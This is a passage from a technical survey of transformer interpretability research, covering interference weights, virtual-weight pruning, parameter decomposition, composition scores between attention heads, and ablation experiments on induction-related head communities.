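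The two definitions can disagree. A feature whose direction has length 1.2 has a virtual weight of 1.44 to itself. Compared with the ideal weight of 1, the extra 0.44 is interference, but by the loss test the whole weight is real, because removing it would wipe out the feature. If the network has dropped a feature, its weight is 0 where the ideal is 1, so the interference is −1 by comparison with the ideal weight and zero by the loss test. Both definitions also require too much computation for large models, since ten million features in each of two layers would have 100 trillion virtual weights between them.

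Training the toy network again from a different random start helps to distinguish real weights from interference weights. Olah and colleagues plotted the virtual weights of one run against those of the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights of the two runs were unrelated. After longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed between runs, while the real weights agreed perfectly. The comparison is easy in the toy network because each feature, such as feature 17, is the same input in both runs. In language models, researchers would first have to match up the features.

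A simple threshold cannot cleanly remove interference weights if they overlap in size with real ones. *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer language model, had found such an overlap between the apparently real and apparently spurious weights of a feature for base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits). To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity matrix with a sparse random matrix $A$, so that the circuit had to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, and put 128 features into 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights then overlapped. Getting both this overlap and an informative comparison between two runs took some tuning, and the combination did not persist when training continued to convergence. The experiment therefore shows that overlap can happen, but not how common it is.

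The interference weights are part of the model's computation and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely, though they are not fully convinced, that these weights can be ignored by researchers who care about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. They think whether the weights can be ignored may be "the pivotal question" for global analysis, which tries to describe a model's circuits for all inputs at once instead of one prompt at a time. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary experiments that a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and to hold all its claims with low confidence.

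### Every connection in a one-layer transformer

The toy networks were built to contain interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, looked for it in a transformer they trained on ordinary English text and code. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

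Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so in this study a transcoder replaces the MLP layer. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict the MLP layer's output from the same input, using a wider hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers treat those units as features, and this transcoder has 4,096 of them. Its prediction error is added back separately, so the model with the transcoder still reproduces the original model's output.

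The basic units are then 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 output scores. Multiplying out every path between them gives six families of virtual weights.

| What the weights connect | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to a score | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to a feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to a score | 16.8 |
| Attended token or position to a score, for four heads | 83.9 |
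| Attended token or position to a feature, for four heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention, for four heads | 104.9 |

These total 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 per parameter. The expansion lists each connection as a separate number, while the original model computes them all through its shared residual stream.

Turner and colleagues' main example is the chemical name ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model must predict the final "E" after the token "IN". No path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because every path scores it fairly highly, while each path ranks a different token first.

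Among the direct connections from "IN", the largest virtual weight goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The example is convincing partly because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so the result doesn't depend on the transcoder and can't be due to badly identified features.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

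Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. If the vector $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each token's score, and $p$ holds the predicted probabilities, then

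$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where the average runs over positions in the text. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the score of token $j$, this becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2 p_j(1-p_j)]$, where $s$ is the strength of the weight's source. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.0000045 at each position where its source has strength 1. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. A large weight can thus do almost nothing if its target is never a plausible next token.

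Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when researchers remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and its unit is the nat. For the same kind of weight, with $t$ as the actual next token,

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

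where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the next token and 0 otherwise. Take $w = 1$, $s = 1$ and $p_j = 0.3$. If $j$ does come next, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats, and if it doesn't, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21. The weight pays for itself only if $j$ follows more than about 21% of the time. Most weights help at some positions and hurt at others in this way, so it takes a great deal of text to find the sign of the average, and Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their random samples. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is a simpler case, because the second term is always zero and the first is always negative.

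That weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves it far down the list and puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which do follow "IN" in capitalised text. The median weight from "IN" to the scores is about a third as large as the largest, but 10,000 times less effective than the most effective one.

The largest weights can still be among the most helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, for example, they go to the first bytes of Chinese characters. Ranking weights by effectiveness also doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones. One feature for the endings of French and other European words has large spurious weights to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves these down, but harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones near the top.

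Another feature shows that even a large, active connection can mean little by itself. It is active at line breaks in blocks of code. Its largest positive direct connections come from positions in the text, but positions also affect it through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so their total contribution is roughly constant. The feature depends instead on attention to earlier code tokens and on negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens, which stop it from becoming active there. Finding this out requires considering all the routes into the feature at once, which a clean interface would make unnecessary.

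### How much can be removed

Across 1,111 weights sampled over the full range of effectiveness, the least effective weights were neither helpful nor harmful, the middle range was mixed, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect this because training puts more pressure on the model to correct a harmful connection the more often that connection changes the output.

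Many weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, against 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. Choosing which weights to remove by their size raised the loss much more. The 15% that remain of the 331 million weights still number about 50 million, some 17 times as many as the original model has parameters. When only 1% were kept, which would make the expanded model about as large as the original, its performance deteriorated badly.

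Ranking weights by a better measure than effectiveness might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and another 12.7% were dead. Even counting only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, tens of percent of the sample remained. If each of these helps a little, no ranking can make the model sparse without losing some of that benefit. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is still dense when described in terms of its tokens and transcoder features.

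Most of the benefit, though, comes from few weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights would hold 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% would hold 99%. The lower figure amounts to about 8 million weights, fewer than three times the original parameter count, which people might find manageable if each weight were easy to interpret. Turner and colleagues leave open which level matters, for good reasons. They measured each weight's helpfulness by removing it alone, and the effects of removing many together need not add up. Finding the best 2.43% would also require measuring all 331 million weights, which takes a lot of computation even for this model. The missing 10% may not be negligible either. Scaled up from the sample to the whole model, and assuming the effects add up, it comes to about 0.6 nats, although removing all the harmful weights would recover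 most of that.

The density may also come from the choice of units. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 that begin one. Describing this token by token takes a million weights. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes about 2,000 weights to define the features and one to connect them. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units like these would help more than better measures of importance. They also acknowledge that several of their transcoder features respond to unrelated things, and that the attention heads probably do too.

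These results come from a very small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, and Olah and colleagues found that interference looks different in networks trained for longer. Evidence from a large model is weaker. Anthropic had found earlier that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens. It suggested that these weights were interference but did not test their effect on the loss.

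For the test of restricted access, the results mean that a large virtual weight between two parts of a model is poor evidence that one uses the other's output. Someone also has to check, on real text, whether the connection has any effect. A developer cannot just delete the spurious connections, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that other connections share. As Turner and colleagues note, removing one therefore does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

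### Looking for modules in the weights

Features describe what a model represents. One might instead look for modules in the parameters that do the computing. Parameter decomposition aims to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which are needed on any one input. Each piece usually has the form $uv^\top$, where $v$ is the direction it reads and $u$ the direction it writes. The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), worked on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, reduced the compute needed. It trains a separate network to predict how much each piece matters on a given input, then shrinks the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same.

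The requirement that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination resembles the test of non-interference. Without it, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text, each producing the right output for that text alone. The result would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and makes the requirement stricter. Its method, VPD, searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it.

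Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a stream of 768 dimensions, VPD produced about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The number in use did not increase when the method was allowed up to eight times as many pieces as in the smallest run, so the pieces are probably not just a result of how many were allowed. Many have roles people can recognise, such as responding to the word "it" or to newlines. In the attention layers, a piece is usually spread over several heads.

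One piece in the third layer is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the score of "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o". They measured side effects by how much the predictions changed elsewhere. A conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects both near emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, it did better only near emoticons. They say they chose this example because it looked easy. The result suggests that some pieces are separable enough to change by hand, though less cleanly than a function in a well-written program.

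The decomposition also leaves out a good deal. Keeping only the pieces that matter on each input, weighted by their predicted importance, raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original model reached after about 9% of its training compute. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces does further harm. After 20 steps of searching for the worst removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so the output no longer resembled the original.

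Bushnaq and colleagues attribute part of this to interference. Circuits that are not in use on an input still produce a little random noise, and an adversary can choose removals that make the noise add up. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because it would exclude short, mostly accurate descriptions because of extremely rare cases. That seems reasonable for someone trying to understand a model, but relaxing the requirement means the pieces are separate only in ordinary use.

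Finding the right pieces does not remove interference between them either, because thousands of pieces still share the same 768 dimensions. Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between pieces to show similar kinds of interference. Olah and colleagues also question whether the pieces should add up at all. For example, a circuit may need to double each of two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. That single weight could count as one piece, but when features share a weight only partly, there may be no natural way to divide it into a sum.

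### Training for sparse connections

Another response is to train the features so that few of them connect. In an ordinary transcoder, features from one layer reconstruct only that layer's MLP output. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, describes the cross-layer version, in which features from earlier layers also help reconstruct later layers' outputs. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, added a switch to every virtual weight between features and penalized the number of switches left on. Whether two features are connected therefore does not depend on the input.

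Drori tried this on Pythia-70m, which has six layers. In one run the median feature kept about 100 incoming connections. One feature, which responds to capitalised words after "of", had 169. Many features and connections looked interpretable, but Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than using ordinary transcoders and looking at the largest virtual weights. Drori expected clear gains only below about 20 connections per feature.

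Reconstruction was poor even with every switch on, because each layer received the imperfect output of the previous layers and the errors accumulated. Many features also never became active. In addition, transcoders tend to split a general feature into narrow ones. A later feature that responds to animals may then need connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds more, although a single "animal" feature would be enough. Sparse connections therefore depend on finding the right units, as Turner and colleagues also suspected.

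The switches are also part of the replacement, not the transformer it imitates. To discourage the replacement from computing the same answers differently, Drori trained it to stay close to a second version that reads the transformer's real activations. The replacement still takes its attention patterns from the transformer, so it doesn't explain how the transformer produces those patterns. Even a perfect result would show that the transformer's behaviour can be described with few connections, but the transformer itself would still use all of them.

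### What unexplained interactions cost a proof

Encapsulation in software lets a programmer check a module once and then rely on its interface. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure how much work is added when encapsulation is missing. It uses an explanation of how a model works to prove a minimum level of accuracy, and counts the arithmetic operations the proof takes. The proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible, much as VPD's adversary does.

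In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and no MLP layer. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They attend much more to larger numbers, with each step up multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copy the number they attend to.

Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy without any knowledge of the mechanism, but takes about $2^{47}$ operations. Treating the attention pattern, the copying and the direct path as separate parts allows a proof with about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, that guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. This works because the mathematics of attention makes it enough to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Reducing the proof further, to about $2^{21}$ operations,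 weakens the guarantee much more. This shorter proof assumes that the direct path always causes the worst distortion it could cause for any final number, so it guarantees only 70.2%, or 34.9% without a trick for separating out the average effect.

The hardest part of the proof was handling what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The table that determines attention is the product of several matrices, and it consists almost entirely of one pattern, "attend to larger numbers", which is about 600 times stronger than the next. Replacing each matrix with a simple approximation leaves only small errors. But without knowing how these errors combine, one has to assume the worst case, and the resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices solves the problem, but it requires computing the interactions one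 by one, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

As with overlapping features, the typical total error is far smaller than the worst case, so a model can work well. But any guarantee that cannot rule out the worst case has to allow for it.

Better explanations of a network allow shorter proofs about its behavior. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) tested competing accounts of how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the rearrangements of five objects. Its new account gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs than the earlier ones. *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes* (2024) extended the approach to an MLP layer that earlier work on modular addition had left unexplained. All of these networks learned small, exact tasks, and Gross and colleagues doubt that random errors in larger models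 will always have a short explanation. For those cases they suggest heuristic guarantees that cover typical inputs instead of the worst ones.

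## What the weights show about which components are connected

The architecture defines attention heads and neurons, so researchers can get their read and write maps directly from the weights. Researchers have to find features first, and any result about how features connect depends on how well they found them. For each component that writes to the stream, researchers can check how well its write map lines up with the read map of every later component. If training reserves a subspace for a few components, their maps should line up with each other but not with those of other components.

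### Scoring the match between a writer and a reader

Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score for pairs of attention heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended it to any writer and reader and called it the coupling coefficient. For a write map $W$ and a read map $R$,

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the overall size of the virtual weights between the two components, and the denominator removes the effect of large weights on either side. $C$ lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when $RW = 0$, which is the condition for exact separation.

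Take a stream with four dimensions and a writer that sends two numbers, one along (1, 0, 0, 0) with strength 2 and one along (0, 1, 0, 0) with strength 1. A reader takes in the first and third entries of the stream, each with strength 1. The only nonzero virtual weight is 2, so

$$C = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.63, \qquad C^2 = 0.4$$

The same number comes out as a weighted average of squared cosines. Measured by squared strength, the writer puts 4/5 of its output into the first direction and 1/5 into the second, while the reader gives half its weight to each of its two directions. The squared cosine is 1 where both use the first direction and 0 for every other combination, so the average is 4/5 × 1/2 = 0.4. In general,

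$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared strength in its $k$-th direction, $q_l$ is the writer's share in its $l$-th, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between them. Squared cosines between random directions average $1/d$, so the chance level of $C^2$ is $1/d$ too, whatever the strengths. Here that is 0.25, and the pair scores above chance. If the reader took in the second and third entries instead, $C^2$ would be 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1, below chance, although it would still share one direction with the writer.

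The score is high only if both components concentrate on the same few directions. Two heads that use the same 64 directions equally strongly get $C^2 = 1/64$, which is 12 times chance in GPT-2 small but far below 1. *formalizing composition*, a post on LessWrong, describes another denominator, proposed by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, that would give this pair a score of 1. Also, a component that reads every direction equally scores exactly $1/d$ with every writer, even though it receives everything they write, so a score at chance is not evidence that two components are separate.

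### Every writer against every reader

Wang computed $C$ for seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The calculation covers heads, neurons, the embedding and unembedding, and the position embedding table in models that have one. It includes every pair in which the reader acts after the writer, which gives 633 million pairs in GPT-2 small and 134 billion in Pythia-6.9B. The Pythia-6.9B calculation took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card because Wang avoided multiplying out the full matrices. The read maps include the fixed steps of normalisation, but not the division that depends on the input.

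Wang compares each score with the distribution of scores that the same two components would get if one of them were rotated at random with its strengths unchanged. Wang derives the exact variance of $C^2$ under such rotations, so each pair gets a z-score, the number of standard deviations its score is above or below chance. Wang calls a pair of heads super-coupled if its z-score is 2 or more and avoidant if it is −2 or less.

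In randomly initialised models, 2% to 3% of head pairs fall on each side. The table gives the shares for the trained models, split by whether the earlier head's output feeds the later head's keys, queries or values.

| Model | Keys: above / below chance | Queries: above / below | Values: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
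| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three kinds of input, between 70% and 89% of each model's head pairs lie at least two standard deviations from chance.

A large z-score does not necessarily mean a large effect, though. For one pair in GPT-2 small, L4H7 to L8H10 (layer 4, head 7 and layer 8, head 10, counting from zero), Wang gives a z-score of 15.7, and −36 for a perfectly perpendicular pair with the same strengths. A perpendicular pair has $C^2 = 0$, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the chance level, and the actual $C^2$ is only about 1.4 times chance. On the same scale, a z-score of −8, the median for avoidant pairs feeding keys in GPT-2 small,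 would put $C^2$ about 22% below chance. The standard deviation is larger for heads with a few dominant directions, so the same z-score is closer to full separation. But many avoidant pairs probably still overlap a good deal, and restricted access in the strict sense would require zero overlap.

### Pairs that avoid each other

Of this evidence, avoidant pairs most resemble encapsulation, because the two heads' maps are closer to perpendicular than expected by chance. Untrained models with the same architecture don't have such pairs, so the architecture alone can't explain them.

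The timing also suggests that training produces these patterns. Pythia's developers published copies of the models from different stages of training, so Wang could repeat the count at each stage. After 1,000 steps, 61% of the pairs feeding keys in Pythia-160m, and 73% of those feeding queries, were already above chance, and none were below. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing. By the end, the avoidant share had risen from 0% to 27% for keys and from 7% to 63% for values. Pythia-2.8B showed the same order. Almost none of its pairs feeding values were avoidant after 1,000 steps, but 9% were after 4,000, and half were by the end of training. One possible explanation is that heads first use the same few useful directions and later shift to different ones as they specialise.

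Overlap below the random baseline doesn't show that training separates heads because they interfere. The null distribution treats all directions as equally available. If one head learns to write about syntax and another learns to read names, for unrelated reasons, their maps could also overlap less than random ones. Wang calls it an open question why avoidance is most common for values. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that most heads in their two-layer model compose much less than random matrices would.

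Wang's second method sets a stricter baseline for avoidance by comparing each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers. By this measure, unusually avoidant pairs occur almost only for values, with 28 in GPT-2 small and 5,229 in Pythia-2.8B, which has about 508,000 head pairs. So the separation is mostly a mild tendency across all heads, and few pairs stand out.

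### Overlap without strength

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score gives most weight to the few directions with the largest strengths, and that it changes when researchers preprocess the weights in standard ways. Their alternative ignores strength and asks only how far two subspaces overlap. The projection kernel is

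$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where $m$ is the dimension of each subspace and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between them, matched up from the smallest. If the subspaces are built from the same set of perpendicular directions, PK is simply the number they share. In the four-dimensional example, PK is 1 whether the reader takes in the writer's strong direction or its weak one, while $C^2$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream, it averages $64^2/768 = 5.3$.

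Yamagiwa and colleagues tested both measures on GPT-2 small, using 36 of its 144 heads whose roles were already known, mostly from a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and scored how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36. A random ranking would score about 0.25. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also did better in two other small language models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The test counts only heads with known roles, so a measure that ranked a real but undiscovered connection highly would score lower for it.

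This does not settle which measure is right, because strength affects what a head receives, and a direction that a head barely reads is hardly part of its input. It is more worrying that the two measures rank the highest-scoring pairs very differently, since those are the pairs we would most want to call connected. Over all pairs in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure it falls to between −0.25 and 0.19.

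Both approaches also suggest that heads form their queries from overlapping subspaces of the residual stream. Of all the pairings that Yamagiwa and colleagues compared, the overlap between different heads' query subspaces differed most from random. *Flag Varieties* (2026), an exploratory study of head geometry, likewise found that query subspaces in pretrained transformers overlap markedly more than random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found only a weak tendency toward separate subspaces, in one layer of their four-layer model. Heads in that layer read from somewhat distinct subspaces, and the subspaces they wrote to were slightly less distinct.

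### Broadcasters, communities and neuron pairs

Wang drew a graph of connections by keeping only the head pairs with unusually high scores for their kind and distance. In GPT-2 small, this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible links. The procedure should keep false discoveries to about 5%.

Heads in the first two layers are mostly broadcasters, meaning that many later heads have read maps that match their write maps. Heads in the middle and later layers are mostly receivers. The embedding is read most widely, since heads and neurons in every layer read its directions more than chance would predict. It resembles a shared variable with one writer and many readers, which is less dangerous than one with many writers, but other components can still add to the same directions later.

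Wang then used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into communities, groups of heads with more links to each other than chance would produce. It found five, with 19 to 38 heads each. Each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so they don't look like stages of a pipeline. Links are also more common between heads in distant layers, joining about 6% of pairs one layer apart and 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads, although Wang gave the algorithm no information about what any head does.

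Modularity, the share of links inside communities minus the share expected by chance, is 0.28. Chance alone would put about a fifth of the links inside groups of these sizes, so roughly half of all links run between communities. That is too many for a programmer to call the communities well encapsulated.

Neurons show a sparser pattern. Each neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, so $C$ for a pair is the absolute cosine between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads. Among GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs, about 14 would have a cosine of at least 0.2 by chance. Wang counted 140,927, which is still only about one pair in 4,400, and most pairs are no more aligned than expected by chance. In 2,066 pairs, which Wang calls wires, the cosine is at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31,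 compared with 0.03 for random pairs. So most wires connect neurons that are sometimes active together, whereas many large virtual weights connect features that never are. The correlation doesn't show that one neuron drives the other, since both might respond to the same input.

### Removing a community of heads

Wang tested the 30-head community by freezing each head's output at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the input. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. The model can predict the repeat only by copying, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second measures in-context copying. In the intact GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.61 nats to 0.21.

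This removed 94.7% of the copying gain. Freezing five control sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing only the five known induction heads removed 60.8%, so the community contains other components that contribute to copying and that the usual way of identifying induction heads misses. Some of these components are redundant. Freezing the head L4H11, which attends to the previous token, removed 1.9%, and freezing the other 24 heads removed 13.5%, but freezing all 25 together removed 72.9%.

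The replications gave mixed results because of the controls. The table uses newly drawn control sets, so its GPT-2 small figures differ slightly from the 1.9% above.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Controls matched by layer | Controls matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
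| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results are clear in GPT-2 small and medium. In GPT-Neo, freezing random heads does nearly as much damage as freezing the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 heads, 43% of the total. It takes up so much of some layers that half of each layer-matched control set consists of community members, so only the size-matched controls are very informative. A community that large is also only loosely a module.

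Freezing the community in GPT-2 small also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so the probability of the actual next token fell to about 60% of its previous value on average. Some of that increase in loss presumably comes from losing copying, which also helps predict ordinary text. The experiment shows that copying depends on this group of heads, but not that the group does nothing else or that it could copy without the other 114 heads.

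### Deleting two directions

Wang's other experiment removed part of the stream instead of a set of heads. Wang took the ten directions that the attention heads, the embedding and the unembedding collectively read and write most, and chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token, because induction depends on where a token stood. Pythia has no table of positions, so Wang had to estimate the positional information by running the model, and the choice there depends on more than the weights. Wang then ran the model with both directions deleted from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

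Each cell gives the share of the copying gain removed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text in nats.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Two main directions of variation in activations | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 1.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 0.1%, +0.0 |
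| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

Two directions out of 4,096 carry something essential for copying in Pythia-6.9B, but the rise in loss means that much else depends on them too. Even the smallest rise, 1.3 nats, cuts the average probability of the right token to about 27% of what it was. Guessing uniformly among some 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats leaves the Pythia models predicting ordinary text about as badly as uniform guessing would.

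GPT-2 small allows a rough check on how much of the damage comes from lost copying. Freezing the 30-head community removed slightly more copying than deleting the two directions did, but it raised the loss by only 0.51 nats, compared with 1.6 for the deletion. At least two thirds of the damage must therefore come from disrupting other functions. Normalisation may account for some of it. If the deleted directions normally make up much of the stream's length, removing them scales up everything else that components read from the stream. This seems most likely in Pythia-6.9B, where one of the two directions lies close to the main direction of variation in the activations.

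Wang reasonably calls this subspace "induction-critical", but it isn't specific to induction. The method selects directions that most heads use, so it was unlikely to find a private channel. The subspace is closer to a global variable that much of the model reads.

### Permitted channels and actual traffic

Wang says explicitly that the map shows potential connections, not what components communicate on any particular input. The spurious virtual weights in small models showed why this distinction matters. Attention is another reason, because two heads with well-matched weights exchange nothing if the reading head attends only to positions where the writing head added nothing.

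Analyzing weights can also miss real connections. Earlier experiments on the name-completion task found that heads that detect a repeated name influence heads that steer the prediction away from it. But Yamagiwa and colleagues report that the overlap between the detectors' write maps and the other heads' key maps is small, and that the link is not among the 30 strongest of its kind. Scores for pairs of heads also don't capture communication through a third component.

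The evidence is also recent and narrow. Wang's map comes from a single-author preprint, its validations concern one ability, and its largest model is small by current standards. In many newer models, including Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, several heads also share one key map and one value map by design, so some of their shared access does not come from training.

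## Whether changing one component affects only its own function

In the tax program, adding one line to `discounted` changed what `with_tax` returned. Researchers can see from a transformer's weights where one component could affect another in this way, but they need experiments on the running model to see whether it does. They remove or replace a component, or add something to the stream, and record what the other components do. Removing a component often does less damage than expected because other components change what they write, whereas removing a module from well-encapsulated software breaks only the code that calls it.

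### Two measures of a component's importance

The score that the unembedding gives a token is called a logit. The final stream is a sum, so one can work out how much each component contributes to a logit. This is direct logit attribution, and it takes three steps. Run the model on a prompt and record what each component adds to the stream at the last position. Fix the scale $s$ of the final normalisation at its value in that run. Then take the dot product of each write $w_k$ with the unembedding direction $u_t$ of token $t$:

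$$\text{contribution}_k = \frac{u_t \cdot w_k}{s}$$

Apart from a constant, the contributions of all the components and the embedding add up to the logit.

To measure a component's importance by ablation, researchers rerun the model on the same prompt with that component's output replaced, let every later component recompute its own output, and see how much the logit changes. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on an unrelated text, which is called resample ablation. Zeros are the crudest choice because later components may rely on the constant part of the component's normal output.

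*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of layers by both attribution and ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and attribution gave the larger number for most prompts and layers. Ablation should have given the larger number, because it removes a component's own contribution and may also break later components that used its output. But some later components had been cancelling what the removed layer wrote, and others took over its function once it was gone.

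### Components that erase earlier writes

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw only hints that components delete what others write to the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked how much of the output of L0H2, a first-layer head, remained in the stream at each depth, using the ratio $a \cdot b / \|b\|^2$, where $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the stream. Almost all of the output remained through the second layer, but the median ratio fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads.

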